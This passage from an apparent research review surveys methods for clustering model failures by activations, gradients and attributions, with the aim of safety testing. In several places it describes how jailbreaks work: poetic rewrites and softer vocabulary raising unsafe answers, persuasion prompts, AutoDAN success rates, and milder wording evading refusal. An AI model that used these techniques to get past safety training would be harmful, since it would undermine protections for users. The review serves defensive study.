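K-means did badly, probably because it groups similar items without using information about errors. The Spotlight's low score on Waterbirds is less surprising, because d'Eon and colleagues had warned that a classifier that relies on backgrounds would mostly represent backgrounds, leaving their method little information about the birds.

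Konforti and colleagues compared these methods with their own, which scored between 0.78 and 1.00. Their method works only on networks that first predict a list of concepts, such as a bird's size or the background, and then derive the answer from those concepts. It clusters mistakes by the predicted concepts, which makes the groups much easier to explain. But a person or another model has to supply the concepts in advance, a weakness the method shares with human taxonomies. The method also found failures that nobody had planted, such as a network misreading a 3 on the right as a 2. These had no known answers, so the researchers could judge them only by looking at examples.

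A method can also score well on precision at ten by finding ten good examples, even if it misses many other failures. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers use the measure anyway because discovered groups often split or merge the known ones, so the share of known groups recovered depends on how testers match the two sets.

### Can people tell what a group means?

Finding a group doesn't help much if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The students saw 20 photographs at a time and described where they thought the model did badly. The groups came from Domino, from another slice discovery method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's mistakes.

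The researchers then collected new photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions this way. The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant.

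Descriptions of groups that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the algorithms select errors. Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 trains in snow and does equally badly in other weather. An algorithm could return the 20 missed trains as a coherent group, and a person would blame the snow without seeing the 80 snowy trains that the model detected.

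People also interpreted the same group differently. The three students who saw each group gave equivalent descriptions in only 25% of cases, and three different descriptions in 30%. One of the few clear groups was broccoli on pizza, which all three recognised.

### From images to written answers

These checks carry over well to language models. Researchers confirmed the horse tag's effect by removing the tag, and confirmed the students' descriptions by finding new photographs that fit them. A safety tester can remove a suspected trigger from a prompt, or write new prompts that fit a description and measure how often the model fails on them.

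Defining an error is harder for open-ended answers. Each photograph in these experiments is labelled with what it shows, so a program can count the mistakes. Without such labels, a method that looks for groups with many failures may instead find the prompts that confuse the judge. Even fixed labels can cause a similar problem. When d'Eon and colleagues simply listed the Amazon reviews with the highest loss, nearly all of them had star ratings that contradicted the text, so the mistakes were in the labels and not in the model's predictions.

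Text also takes longer to inspect than images. A person can see in seconds that 20 photographs all show snow, but has to read 20 long prompts and their answers to find what they share, which may be a tone or a style of argument. d'Eon and colleagues had trouble seeing patterns even in short reviews, so they listed the words that were unusually common in each region. That works for identifying Spanish text, but it probably wouldn't reveal a persuasion technique that can be worded in many ways.

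Finally, it is less obvious what to cluster for text. Heat maps of photographs can share one grid, and the horse tag is nearly always near the bottom of it. Prompts have no such grid, which is one reason to attribute answers to parts of the model instead of to words. An image classifier's last hidden layer also gives one vector per image, while a language model's gives one per token. For a question-answering model, d'Eon and colleagues used the vector for a single special token. The resulting regions captured the two topics with the highest loss but little else that made sense, and they concluded that they probably needed a richer representation.

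## How are prompts clustered by activations, and do the clusters match human harm categories?

How prompts cluster by their activations depends largely on the researcher's choices, including which layer and token the activations come from. Activations usually separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but finer clusters match human harm categories poorly and often reflect the prompts' wording or format instead.

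A typical procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a layer and one or more token positions.
2. Pool the vectors into one per prompt, usually by averaging.
3. Normalise them, so that a few large numbers don't drown out the rest.
4. Reduce the number of dimensions, perhaps from thousands to three.
5. Choose how many clusters to look for, often with the silhouette score.
6. Run a clustering algorithm such as k-means.
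7. Read prompts from each cluster and compare the clusters with known labels.

### Which layer and which token?

A single prompt can produce many activation vectors to choose from. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) took activations from a small Qwen model at 15 layers, five points within each layer and 16 positions in the prompt and answer, which gives up to 1,200 vectors per prompt.

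The choice of layer matters because some differences barely appear in early layers. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that refused harmful requests equally often, although one model in each pair had earlier been trained on harmful examples. It counted the dangerous concepts readable from the activations at each layer. The two models barely differed at the first layer. The gap widened in deeper layers, and in the 4-billion-parameter model it peaked near the midpoint of the network.

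Researchers often choose a layer by trying them all and keeping the one that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Maruyama and Pace chose layer 15 of the open model Olmo 3 7B this way in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*. This is sensible for studying harm, but it uses human labels to pick the vectors. If clusters from that layer then separate harmful from harmless prompts, that is partly because the layer was chosen to separate them.

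The clusters can change completely depending on which token's activations are used. Chat software adds a few special tokens after the user's last word to close the user's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, they found the centre of the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and the centre for harmless ones that it accepted. They then checked which centre was closer to each instruction that the model had handled wrongly.

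*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found that activations grouped requests by harm at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt, a few tokens later. Harmful requests that the model had accepted were closer to refused harmful requests at the first position, but closer to accepted harmless requests at the second. Of the nearby positions tested, only the end of the instruction showed the grouping by harm.

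Zhao and colleagues also tested the difference by steering. The harmfulness direction runs from the harmless centre to the harmful one, and a similar comparison of accepted and refused prompts gives the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding either direction to the activations of a harmless request could make a model refuse it. The researchers then asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

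A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" refers to the direction's function of making the model produce words of refusal, which may be shallower than declining a request. The objection affects what the refusal direction means more than how it differs from the harmfulness direction. *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable.

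Activations can indicate whether a model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and complied anyway, which a text embedding can't. If the model recognised the harm, its activations at the end of the instruction should resemble those for other harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier based on the harm grouping and tested it on persuasion prompts that had got past Qwen2's safety training. It identified 75% of them as harmful, so in most of these failures Qwen2 recognised the harm but didn't refuse. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta, identified 17.8%.

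However, Zhao and colleagues calculated their centres from prompts they had already labelled as harmful or harmless, and as refused or accepted. An algorithm without those labels might have grouped the same activations quite differently.

### How the later steps shape the groups

Averaging over tokens can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose one token scores 10 on some measure of harm and the rest score 0. The average is 2 in a prompt of five tokens and 0.2 in a prompt of fifty, so the longer prompt looks almost harmless. Taking the largest value gives 10 in both cases, but then a single alarming word can make a harmless prompt look harmful. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect harm from activations. One probe scored the word "weapons" 0.92 out of 1 in a sentence about a chef's kitchen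 knives.

A toy example shows what the remaining steps can do. Suppose pooling has left two numbers per prompt, one for format (10 for a poem, −10 for prose) and one for harm (1 for harmful, −1 for harmless). There are four prompts: a harmful poem (10, 1), a harmless poem (10, −1), a harmful prose request (−10, 1) and a harmless prose request (−10, −1).

| Treatment before k-means with two clusters | Resulting groups |
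|---|---|
| None | Poems and prose |
| Keep only the direction with the most variation | Poems and prose, with harm lost for good |
| Scale both numbers to the same spread | Format or harm, depending on the starting centres |
| Subtract the average poem from poems and the average prose prompt from prose | Harmful and harmless |

The second row shows principal component analysis (PCA) with one component kept. PCA keeps the directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. Here format accounts for 99% of the variation, so a tester who kept 99% of it would lose all the information about harm. The last row recovers harm only because someone knew that format was a problem and had labelled the poems.

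The silhouette score doesn't help either. The split into poems and prose scores 0.90, which looks good enough to stop there, but only further splitting would reveal the difference in harm. Four clusters would separate all four kinds of prompt. Real prompts also vary in language, length, topic and tone, and any of these could split the data before harm does.

Researchers often use the adjusted Rand index to compare clusters with human labels. It counts the pairs of items that both groupings put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance agreement. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. With 100 prompts of each of the four kinds, the split by format and the split by harm would score about 0 against each other, though both are real. Clusters with a low score against human categories may therefore still be meaningful.

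### Poems, prose and shared vocabulary

A real model gave a result much like the toy example. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied why rewriting a harmful request as a poem so often gets past a model's safety training. They took 1,197 prose prompts from AILuminate and had DeepSeek-R1 write 1,200 poems with the same harmful intent. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems.

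The researchers used attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. The other studies here use layer activations, but the steps are similar. For each of the first 50 tokens of the answer, the researchers took the largest weight across the 40 attention heads in each layer. They then averaged these weights for each combination of three phases of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of prompt token, such as figurative language, harmful instructions and punctuation. This gave 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 numbers per prompt.

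Sorokoletova and colleagues plotted the prompts on three principal components, which captured 79.4% of the variation. The poems formed a compact group, while the prose spread over a much larger area that partly overlapped it. Prompts with safe and unsafe answers were mixed throughout. The researchers call this clustering, but they identified the groups from the plot rather than with a clustering algorithm.

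They also trained probes on the 72 numbers, which is a stricter test because a probe can use differences that a plot doesn't show. A probe distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes trained to distinguish safe from unsafe answers reached only 67.3% within prose and 65.8% within poems, where guessing would give about 50%. These results are weak, given that the numbers came from the answer as well as the prompt.

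Length may explain some of the separation by format, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. The researchers averaged over tokens to allow for this, but averaging doesn't remove every effect of length. The attention weights within a head add up to one, so each token in a longer prompt tends to get a smaller share.

Grouping by format would be useful to a tester who knew nothing about the prompts, since the poems drew unsafe responses more than four times as often as the prose. But anyone can recognise a poem by reading it, and the groups don't show which poems will draw unsafe responses.

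They may not show what caused the failures either. In a smaller experiment with 30 pairs, the model refused 5 poems that had drawn unsafe answers once the rhyme was removed. It gave unsafe answers to 7 prose prompts it had refused once rhyme was added. But to make those 7 rhyme, the researchers had to replace explicit harmful words, and they concluded that the change of vocabulary was responsible. They attribute the success of the poems to a build-up of unusual style and softer vocabulary, not to any single poetic device.

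#### An untrained model can separate harms

Vocabulary alone can produce convincing harm groups. Maruyama and Pace studied Olmo 3 7B at 39 stages of training. Their harmful prompts came from seven harm categories in the BeaverTails dataset, and their harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from Alpaca. For each category, they drew a line from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one and checked how well that line separated new prompts.

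Maruyama and Pace found scores of about 0.9 or more (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect) near the start of training, when the model's weights were still close to random. Such a model can't have learned anything about harm, but it turns the same word into the same vector each time, so prompts that share words get similar activations. When another model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, the early scores fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. They rose as training went on, which suggests that the trained model represents something beyond vocabulary.

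Sentence structure also affected the scores. In one test, the harmless prompts were copies of harmful ones with the harmful content replaced, and the untrained model scored close to chance. When the harmless copies were also phrased differently, some of the high early scores returned.

Sparse autoencoder features can have the same problem, despite their readable labels. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined a feature that was active on passages of step-by-step problem solving. The feature responded to technical and geometric words, and was strongly active even on a description of a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle. A tester who grouped prompts by this feature and labelled the group "reasoning" would be wrong about what the prompts had in common.

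### Do models have harm categories of their own?

Activations might still contain something like a list of harms when wording is controlled for. Shah and colleagues looked for one in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, they trained a separate probe to find a direction in the activations that distinguishes the subcategory's ten questions from ten harmless Alpaca prompts.

The 55 directions were nearly the same. At every layer but one, a single shared direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. This leaves less room for separate categories but doesn't rule them out. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) share 99% of their squared length but differ in the second number.

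Shah and colleagues therefore ran k-means on the 55 directions and compared the clusters with CatQA's categories. The adjusted Rand index averaged 0.0003 over the 32 layers, which is what chance would give. It was highest at layer 18 (0.072) and lowest at layer 19 (−0.056), and such a swing between neighbouring layers looks like noise.

The experiment could easily have missed faint categories, because ten questions are very few for estimating a direction in 4,096 dimensions. Every probe also compared CatQA questions with Alpaca prompts, so part of the shared direction may come from differences in how the two datasets are written. The probes' accuracy fell from 90% on held-out text from the same sources to 65% on harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets, as expected if they had partly learned the style of the original datasets.

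Even so, steering Llama away from the shared direction reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, from 94% to 50%. On Qwen2 7B, AutoDAN succeeded every time, with or without the same steering.

Maruyama and Pace found that in Olmo, the directions for violence, drugs, financial crime and nonviolent crime were close together, the direction for privacy was far from them, and those for hate speech and discrimination were in between. But a rough version of this arrangement already existed at the start of training, so shared words probably account for some of it.

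Categories of behaviour are also hard to recover from activations. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 56,931 sentences from the written reasoning of four models that had complied with harmful requests. The 16 labels describe what each sentence does, such as overriding a refusal, excusing the user's intentions or breaking a harmful task into steps. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained probes to predict the labels, keeping the best layer for each model. The probes scored above 0.85 (1.0 is perfect) at separating harmful sentences from the rest, but only 0.46 to 0.50 with all 16 labels.

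Choosing among 16 labels is harder than choosing between two, and the right label was among the probes' top five predictions about 97% of the time. Some labels also depend on what comes later. A warning that something is illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, and as a show of safety if it then helps. Still, these probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples and k-means would have none, so it seems unlikely that clustering would recover the 16 categories.

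### What remains after removing general harm

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, asked what the small category-specific part does. They used CatQA's 11 categories and tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each category, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed in intent but were close in topic and form. One pair consists of a request for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis and the same request for heirloom tomatoes. Such pairs control for wording much better than comparisons between harmful questions and unrelated instructions.

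The researchers read the activations at the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had found the grouping by harm. They then calculated each category's residual in three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation of the category's harmless prompts from that of its harmful prompts. This gives the category's harm vector, v.
2. Do the same for another 100 pairs drawn from all 11 categories, and scale the result to a length of one. This gives the general harm direction, g.
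3. Remove from v whatever lies along g. The category residual is v − (v · g)g.

If a category's vector v is (3, 1) and the general harm direction g is (1, 0), then v · g is 3, and subtracting 3g from v leaves a residual of (0, 1). The residual is always perpendicular to the general harm direction at that layer. It might contain a kind of harm specific to the category, or only the category's subject matter.

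To find out which, Park and colleagues added each residual to the activations of harmless Alpaca prompts. They asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues had done, and counted how often its answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". In a separate test, they counted how often the model refused a prompt it would otherwise have answered.

The residuals for hate and adult content had the largest effect on judged harm in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller positive effects. The other five, for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice, had little or no effect, so their category-specific part seems to be mostly subject matter.

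The residuals ranked in much the same order across models by how harmful they made a prompt seem, but less so by how strongly they led to refusal. The table gives the rank correlations between models across the 11 categories, where 1 means the same order.

| Models compared | Judged harm | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

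With only 11 categories, a correlation of 0.59 is just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The adult content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. A group based on one model's representation of harmfulness might therefore apply to another model even if a group based on refusal does not.

Within each model, residuals that raised judged harm usually raised refusals too, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. In Qwen, however, the hate residual raised the share of prompts judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but produced only 1.0% refusals, while the illegal activity residual raised that share by 5.1 points and produced 7.1% refusals.

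Qwen had refused every hateful prompt that went into the residual, because Park and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. The result therefore means only that the hate-specific part of the activations doesn't produce refusals by itself, at least at the strength they used. General harm or some other signal presumably produces most of the refusals. The selection also excluded harmful requests that the model had answered, which are the ones a safety tester most wants to understand.

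Park and colleagues also added a residual at one layer and measured general harm at later layers. Most residuals increased general harm more than random perpendicular directions did, and the effect was usually strongest when they were added in the middle or later layers. Categories that look separate from general harm at one layer can therefore contribute to it at later layers, which is another reason clusters can change from layer to layer.

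All these results held on a second set of 100 harmless prompts. But the three models are similar in size, and the study used a single taxonomy. It also identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss refusals worded differently. Qwen needed stronger steering than the other two models to have much effect, so only the order of its categories can be compared with theirs, not the size of the effects.

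### Looking for groups without labels

All of these studies of harm begin with categories that people wrote, so they can show whether a model's activations match those categories but can't reveal new ones. Only Shah and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to look for groups of harms, and they ran it on 55 directions that already represented human-written subcategories.

Averaging by category can remove a new group. In the earlier example, forty prompts with a shared internal property made up 4% of every category. If the property adds 10 to one activation value in those prompts, it adds 0.4 to that value's average in every category. The general harm vector gains the same 0.4, so subtracting it removes the property from the residuals. Park and colleagues' method would treat the property as part of what all harmful prompts have in common.

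There is some evidence that prompts form groups that cut across harm categories. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser et al., 2025) used 35 attack methods to collect 10,800 attempts to jailbreak open models. Probes trained on activations predicted well which attempts would succeed, but only for attack methods included in their training data. This suggests that different attacks work through different internal mechanisms. The attack methods are also human labels, but they describe a prompt's technique rather than the content it requests.

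LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) use no labelled examples in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*. They put the same question before every prompt, such as whether the prompt is malicious. They then run the model with and without the question and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference shows how the question changes the model's processing of that prompt.

Subtracting a prompt's activations without the question from its activations with the question can remove features, such as format, that are present in both. Suppose adding the question moves a harmful poem from (5, 1) to (5, 3), a harmful prose request from (−5, 1) to (−5, 3), and a harmless poem from (5, 1) to (5, −1). Clustering the original activations groups the two poems. The changes are (0, 2), (0, 2) and (0, −2), so clustering them groups the two harmful requests instead.

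The method worked well for simple concepts. LeVi and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B whether each of 80 objects could be found in the desert, then tried to predict its answers from its activations. Using the differences instead of the original activations raised the score from 0.86 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. For the question about malicious prompts, the best version raised it only from 0.62 to 0.66. When the model's verdict on a prompt disagreed with the dataset's label, the predictions matched the model's verdict 73.7% of the time, so the method captures the model's own judgement, which may be wrong.

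The researchers compared eight ways of reading the activations, and the results depended heavily on which one they used. In one experiment, they tried to predict which of six datasets would most improve a classifier for malicious prompts by measuring how similar each dataset's activations were to the target's. With cosine similarity, the correlation between similarity and benefit was only 0.03 for the original activations and reached 0.37 for activation differences. Subtracting the question's own activations as well brought it back to about zero. With another similarity measure, the original activations were the best single predictor, predicting the right dataset in 52% of trials, compared with 17% for guessing.

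The study's best result came from a combination of three measures that chose the right dataset in 18 of 19 trials (94.7%). The other 31 of the 50 trials lacked the groups of prompts that the combination needs. The researchers also picked the combination using the same trials they used to report its success. The best combination that could be applied to all 50 trials was right 62% of the time.

The method is "unsupervised" in that nobody labels the prompts, but a person still writes the question, which determines what the method can find. Asking whether prompts are malicious won't reveal that a model is vulnerable to prompts written as poetry. LeVi and colleagues also did not cluster the differences. Clustering them might reveal several kinds of prompt among those a model judges malicious, including kinds nobody had thought to ask about.

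## What changes when prompts are clustered by gradients or attributions?

Clustering by activations groups prompts by what a model represents, whereas clustering by gradients or attributions tries to group them by what the model uses to produce a particular output, so the groups depend on which output the researcher chooses. Researchers have found coherent groups with three methods of this or a closely related kind, but all three sorted small language models' next-token predictions in ordinary text, not safety prompts.

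### Similar activations, different attributions

Suppose a model represents each request with three numbers, one each for harmful intent, alarming words and format. A later layer turns them into a refusal score, which equals the intent number if the format number is zero or above and the alarming-words number otherwise.

| | Activations (intent, words, format) | Refusal score | Gradient | Attribution |
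|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | (2, 2, 0.1) | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Request B | (2, 2, −0.1) | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

The two sets of activations have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so almost any algorithm would put the requests in the same cluster, but the attributions have a cosine similarity of 0. This difference matters to a tester because the model refuses both requests as written, but milder wording would reduce B's score to 0 and get it past the refusal, while A's score would stay at 2.

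This example depends on the later layer being nonlinear. If the score were a fixed weighted sum of the activations, every prompt would have the same gradient, and the attributions would be the activations, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Attributions therefore add little near the end of a network, where little computation remains.

### Grouping predictions by their loss gradients

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that language models learn many separate skills, called quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or continue a numbered list. On this view, larger models do better because they have learned more quanta, starting with the most frequently used.

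The researchers clustered next-token predictions by their loss gradients to look for quanta. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a confident, correct prediction has a loss near zero. The gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights, the numbers set by training, not its activations. If two predictions rely on the same part of the model, their gradients should be large for the same weights.

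The method, quanta discovery from gradients, has five steps:

1. Collect 10,000 tokens that the model predicts with a loss below 0.1, which means a probability above 90%. Leave out tokens that the model could simply copy from earlier in the text.
2. Compute the loss gradient for each token, using the weights in the attention and MLP layers. The researchers left out the embedding weights because these may say more about which tokens go in and come out than about the computation in between.
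3. Scale each gradient to a length of one, so that only its direction counts.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity c of every pair and convert it to 1 − arccos(c)/π. A cosine of 1 becomes 1, a cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.67, and a cosine of 0 becomes 0.5.
5. Run spectral clustering on these similarities, with 400 clusters.

The researchers applied the method to the smallest model in the open Pythia family, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. Many, but not all, of the clusters were coherent. Most contained predictions of the same token, usually for a consistent reason, but one contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, even though the numbers differed. In another small model, trained on children's stories, one cluster consisted of commas after phrases such as "a few moments later".

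Spectral clustering assigns each token to one cluster, which makes sense only if a single quantum explains each prediction. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to a typical prediction. A harmful request might also succeed for several reasons, such as a poetic form and a false claim of authority, but spectral clustering would still put it in one group.

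The researchers also tried the method on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks. Samples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but the cluster sizes were wrong. The tenth-largest cluster should have been about 4% as large as the largest, but the slope they measured for cluster sizes implies about 8%. A tester therefore shouldn't treat cluster size as a reliable guide to how common a failure mode is.

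Even for this tiny model, comparing 10,000 gradients took a few hours on a powerful GPU, and Michaud and colleagues call the method "neither very principled nor scalable". *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) presents a later, related method that clusters examples by how their loss changes along chosen weight directions during training. It also recovers interpretable skills, but it needs a record of the training run, which outside testers rarely have.

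### From clusters to circuits

Marks and colleagues extended this approach and added a step that helps to explain each cluster. They used Pythia-70M, which is the same small model with its embeddings counted. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Select texts in which the model confidently predicts the correct next token, again leaving out simple copying.
2. Turn each text into a vector. The researchers tried raw activations, SAE features, the estimated effects of either on the prediction, and gradients for the weights.
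3. Cluster the vectors. They used spectral clustering on 8,192 texts for most kinds of vector. For weight gradients they used 100,000 texts, compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by adding and subtracting random selections of its entries, and ran k-means.
4. For each cluster, find the SAE features with the largest average effect on the prediction, and the links between them. These features and links form a circuit.

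The researchers estimated effects for the circuits using integrated gradients, averaging the gradient at ten points between zero and the actual activation. In the earlier example, where the simple attribution was 1.0 and the true effect was 0.5, the ten-point average gives 0.45. In Pythia-70M, the simple attribution was accurate for most components but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where the ten-point average was much more accurate.

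The pipeline produced thousands of circuits without anyone naming a behaviour in advance. Some of these circuits showed that a cluster that had looked like a single skill combined different mechanisms. In one cluster, the model predicts the next number in a list, partly with general features for counting upwards and partly with narrow features that recognise a specific repeated pattern. In another, the model predicts "to" before a verb, but it handles "They were excited to" differently from "They asked us to".

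Marks and colleagues call evaluating the clusters and circuits "an important open problem". Without an agreed measure of quality, it's hard to say which of their vectors produced the best clusters, or whether attributions improved on activations.

Stronger evidence that attributions can show what a model uses comes from a single known task, not from clusters. Researchers trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, it identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time. The researchers then used attributions to find 67 influential features and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. They abandoned the same exercise with neurons because they couldn't tell what the neurons meant.

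### Clusters from small changes to the weights

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used many small changes to a model's weights where the other methods use a gradient. They calculated a susceptibility for each token and each component of the model, such as an attention head:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here L is the model's overall loss, ℓ is the loss on the token, and φ is the rise in L when only that component's weights change. The covariance is taken over many settings of the weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low L.

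As a simplified example, suppose three changes to an attention head raise the overall loss by 0, 1 and 2, while ℓ − L for one token is 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The covariance is −0.33, and the susceptibility is its negative, 0.33. If a second token's values are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, its susceptibility is −0.33. Repeating the calculation for 32 components gives each token a vector of 32 numbers.

According to the researchers' theory, two tokens should have similar vectors if they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned the relevant patterns. Tokens that differ only in a pattern the model hasn't learned can end up in the same cluster, so the clusters depend on the model as well as the text.

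#### Finding the 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 tokens with their contexts from each of 13 collections, including code, legal documents and emails. They ran the resulting 780,000 token-context pairs through Pythia-14M, a smaller model added to the same family. They then linked each pair to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance, the share of a group's link weight that leads outside it. If a group's links have a total weight of 100 and the links leading outside have a weight of 10, its conductance is 0.1.

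The algorithm starts from a random pair and ranks the others by how often a random walk from that pair would visit them. It then cuts the ranking at the point where the resulting group has the lowest conductance. It rejects groups of fewer than 20 pairs. It also rejects groups that contain almost everything the walk reached, since these usually come from a dense central mass with no clear boundaries. It then removes the pairs it has dealt with and starts again.

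This produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 pairs each. They cover at most 64% of the data, so more than a third of the pairs belong to no cluster. If clustering left out a similar share of the prompts in a safety test, evaluators would need to report the failure rate on those prompts separately.

The clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk goes into one set of clusters when it means multiplication and another when it marks text for emphasis, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Different tokens, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, can also share a cluster. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the clusters and the researchers reviewed the labels. They found that a single theme described more than 90% of the pairs in most of a random sample of 30 clusters.

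#### Checks on the clusters

The researchers compared the clusters with SAE features from Pythia-70M, because no SAEs were available for the smaller model. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the relevant token in at least 80% of the texts sampled from that cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match, and nearly all of the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens sampled from other clusters. This is good evidence that the two methods pick up some of the same patterns. The unmatched clusters may still be real patterns, since an SAE can represent a token with several features, while each pair belongs to at most one cluster.

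Gordon and colleagues also checked whether the original clusters held together in five larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. In every model, the clusters had significantly lower conductance than random groups, which had a conductance of about 1. However, running the whole method on the larger models produced only 241 to 358 clusters. The researchers suggest that sampling the weights gets harder as models grow, and that distances between longer vectors are noisier.

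The clusters' persistence across models is encouraging, but it also suggests that many of them reflect regularities in the text that any competent model would learn. Such clusters would make models easier to compare but would be less useful for finding a weakness specific to one model.

As a final check, the researchers replaced their sampled weights with ones made by adding random noise to the trained weights. The algorithm still found 288 clusters, but these were smaller, contained a narrower range of tokens and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The sampling seems to help, but it takes a lot of compute, with even the 14-million-parameter model using 16 H200 GPUs for up to five days.

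### Do gradients group skills or answer formats?

Pythia models predict text and have had no training to refuse requests. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) used Gemma 3 4B, a Google chat model that is closer to the models safety testers care about. Rosser fine-tuned it on 5,000 instruction-response pairs and computed the loss gradient for each pair. The method then expressed each gradient as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of 500, much as an SAE does with activations, so an example can belong to several groups.

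The clearest directions corresponded to types of task, such as answering factual questions, correcting grammar or doing arithmetic, rather than to subjects. Most directions were much less clear. Only 43 of the 500 had a coherence above 0.1, where coherence is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a direction's top examples. Two directions concerned a kind of refusal unrelated to safety, in which the model asked for missing text when an instruction came without any.

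Steering the weights along some of these directions had large effects. One of the "refusal" directions reduced the share of answers that asked for missing text from 50% to zero. The direction for bulleted lists raised their use from 33% to 94%, even though its coherence was only 0.103.

Rosser interprets the groups as shared computational strategies. But bulleted and numbered lists had separate directions, so the gradients may mostly reflect what the answer looks like.

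Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, and wrote the answers in seven formats, including true or false, multiple-choice letters and JSON (a structured data format). This let them compare gradients for different tasks in the same format and for the same task in different formats.

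Answer format affected gradient similarity far more than task did. After a correction for noise, gradients for different tasks with the same type of answer format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, while gradients for the same task with different types of format had a similarity of about 0. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues left out the embedding weights, so shared answer tokens could not have produced the result through those weights.

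This fits Michaud and colleagues' finding that most of their clusters group predictions of a single token. A tester who grouped harmful prompts by the loss gradients of the model's answers would probably get separate groups for short refusals, numbered instructions and essays. Kim and colleagues studied question answering and gradients for the weights, so attributions to internal features might be less affected. Keeping the output wording the same for every prompt would still be wise.

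### Choosing what to explain

To apply these methods to safety prompts, a tester needs a target, a single number for the gradients or attributions to explain. One option is the log-probability of refusing minus the log-probability of complying, measured with fixed openings:

target = log P("I can't") − log P("Sure, here")

If the model gives these openings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the target is log 3, or about 1.1. Because the same two openings apply to every prompt, differences in the format of the full answers don't affect the target. The weakness is that probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 give the same target, even though the model would then start its answer another way 92% of the time.

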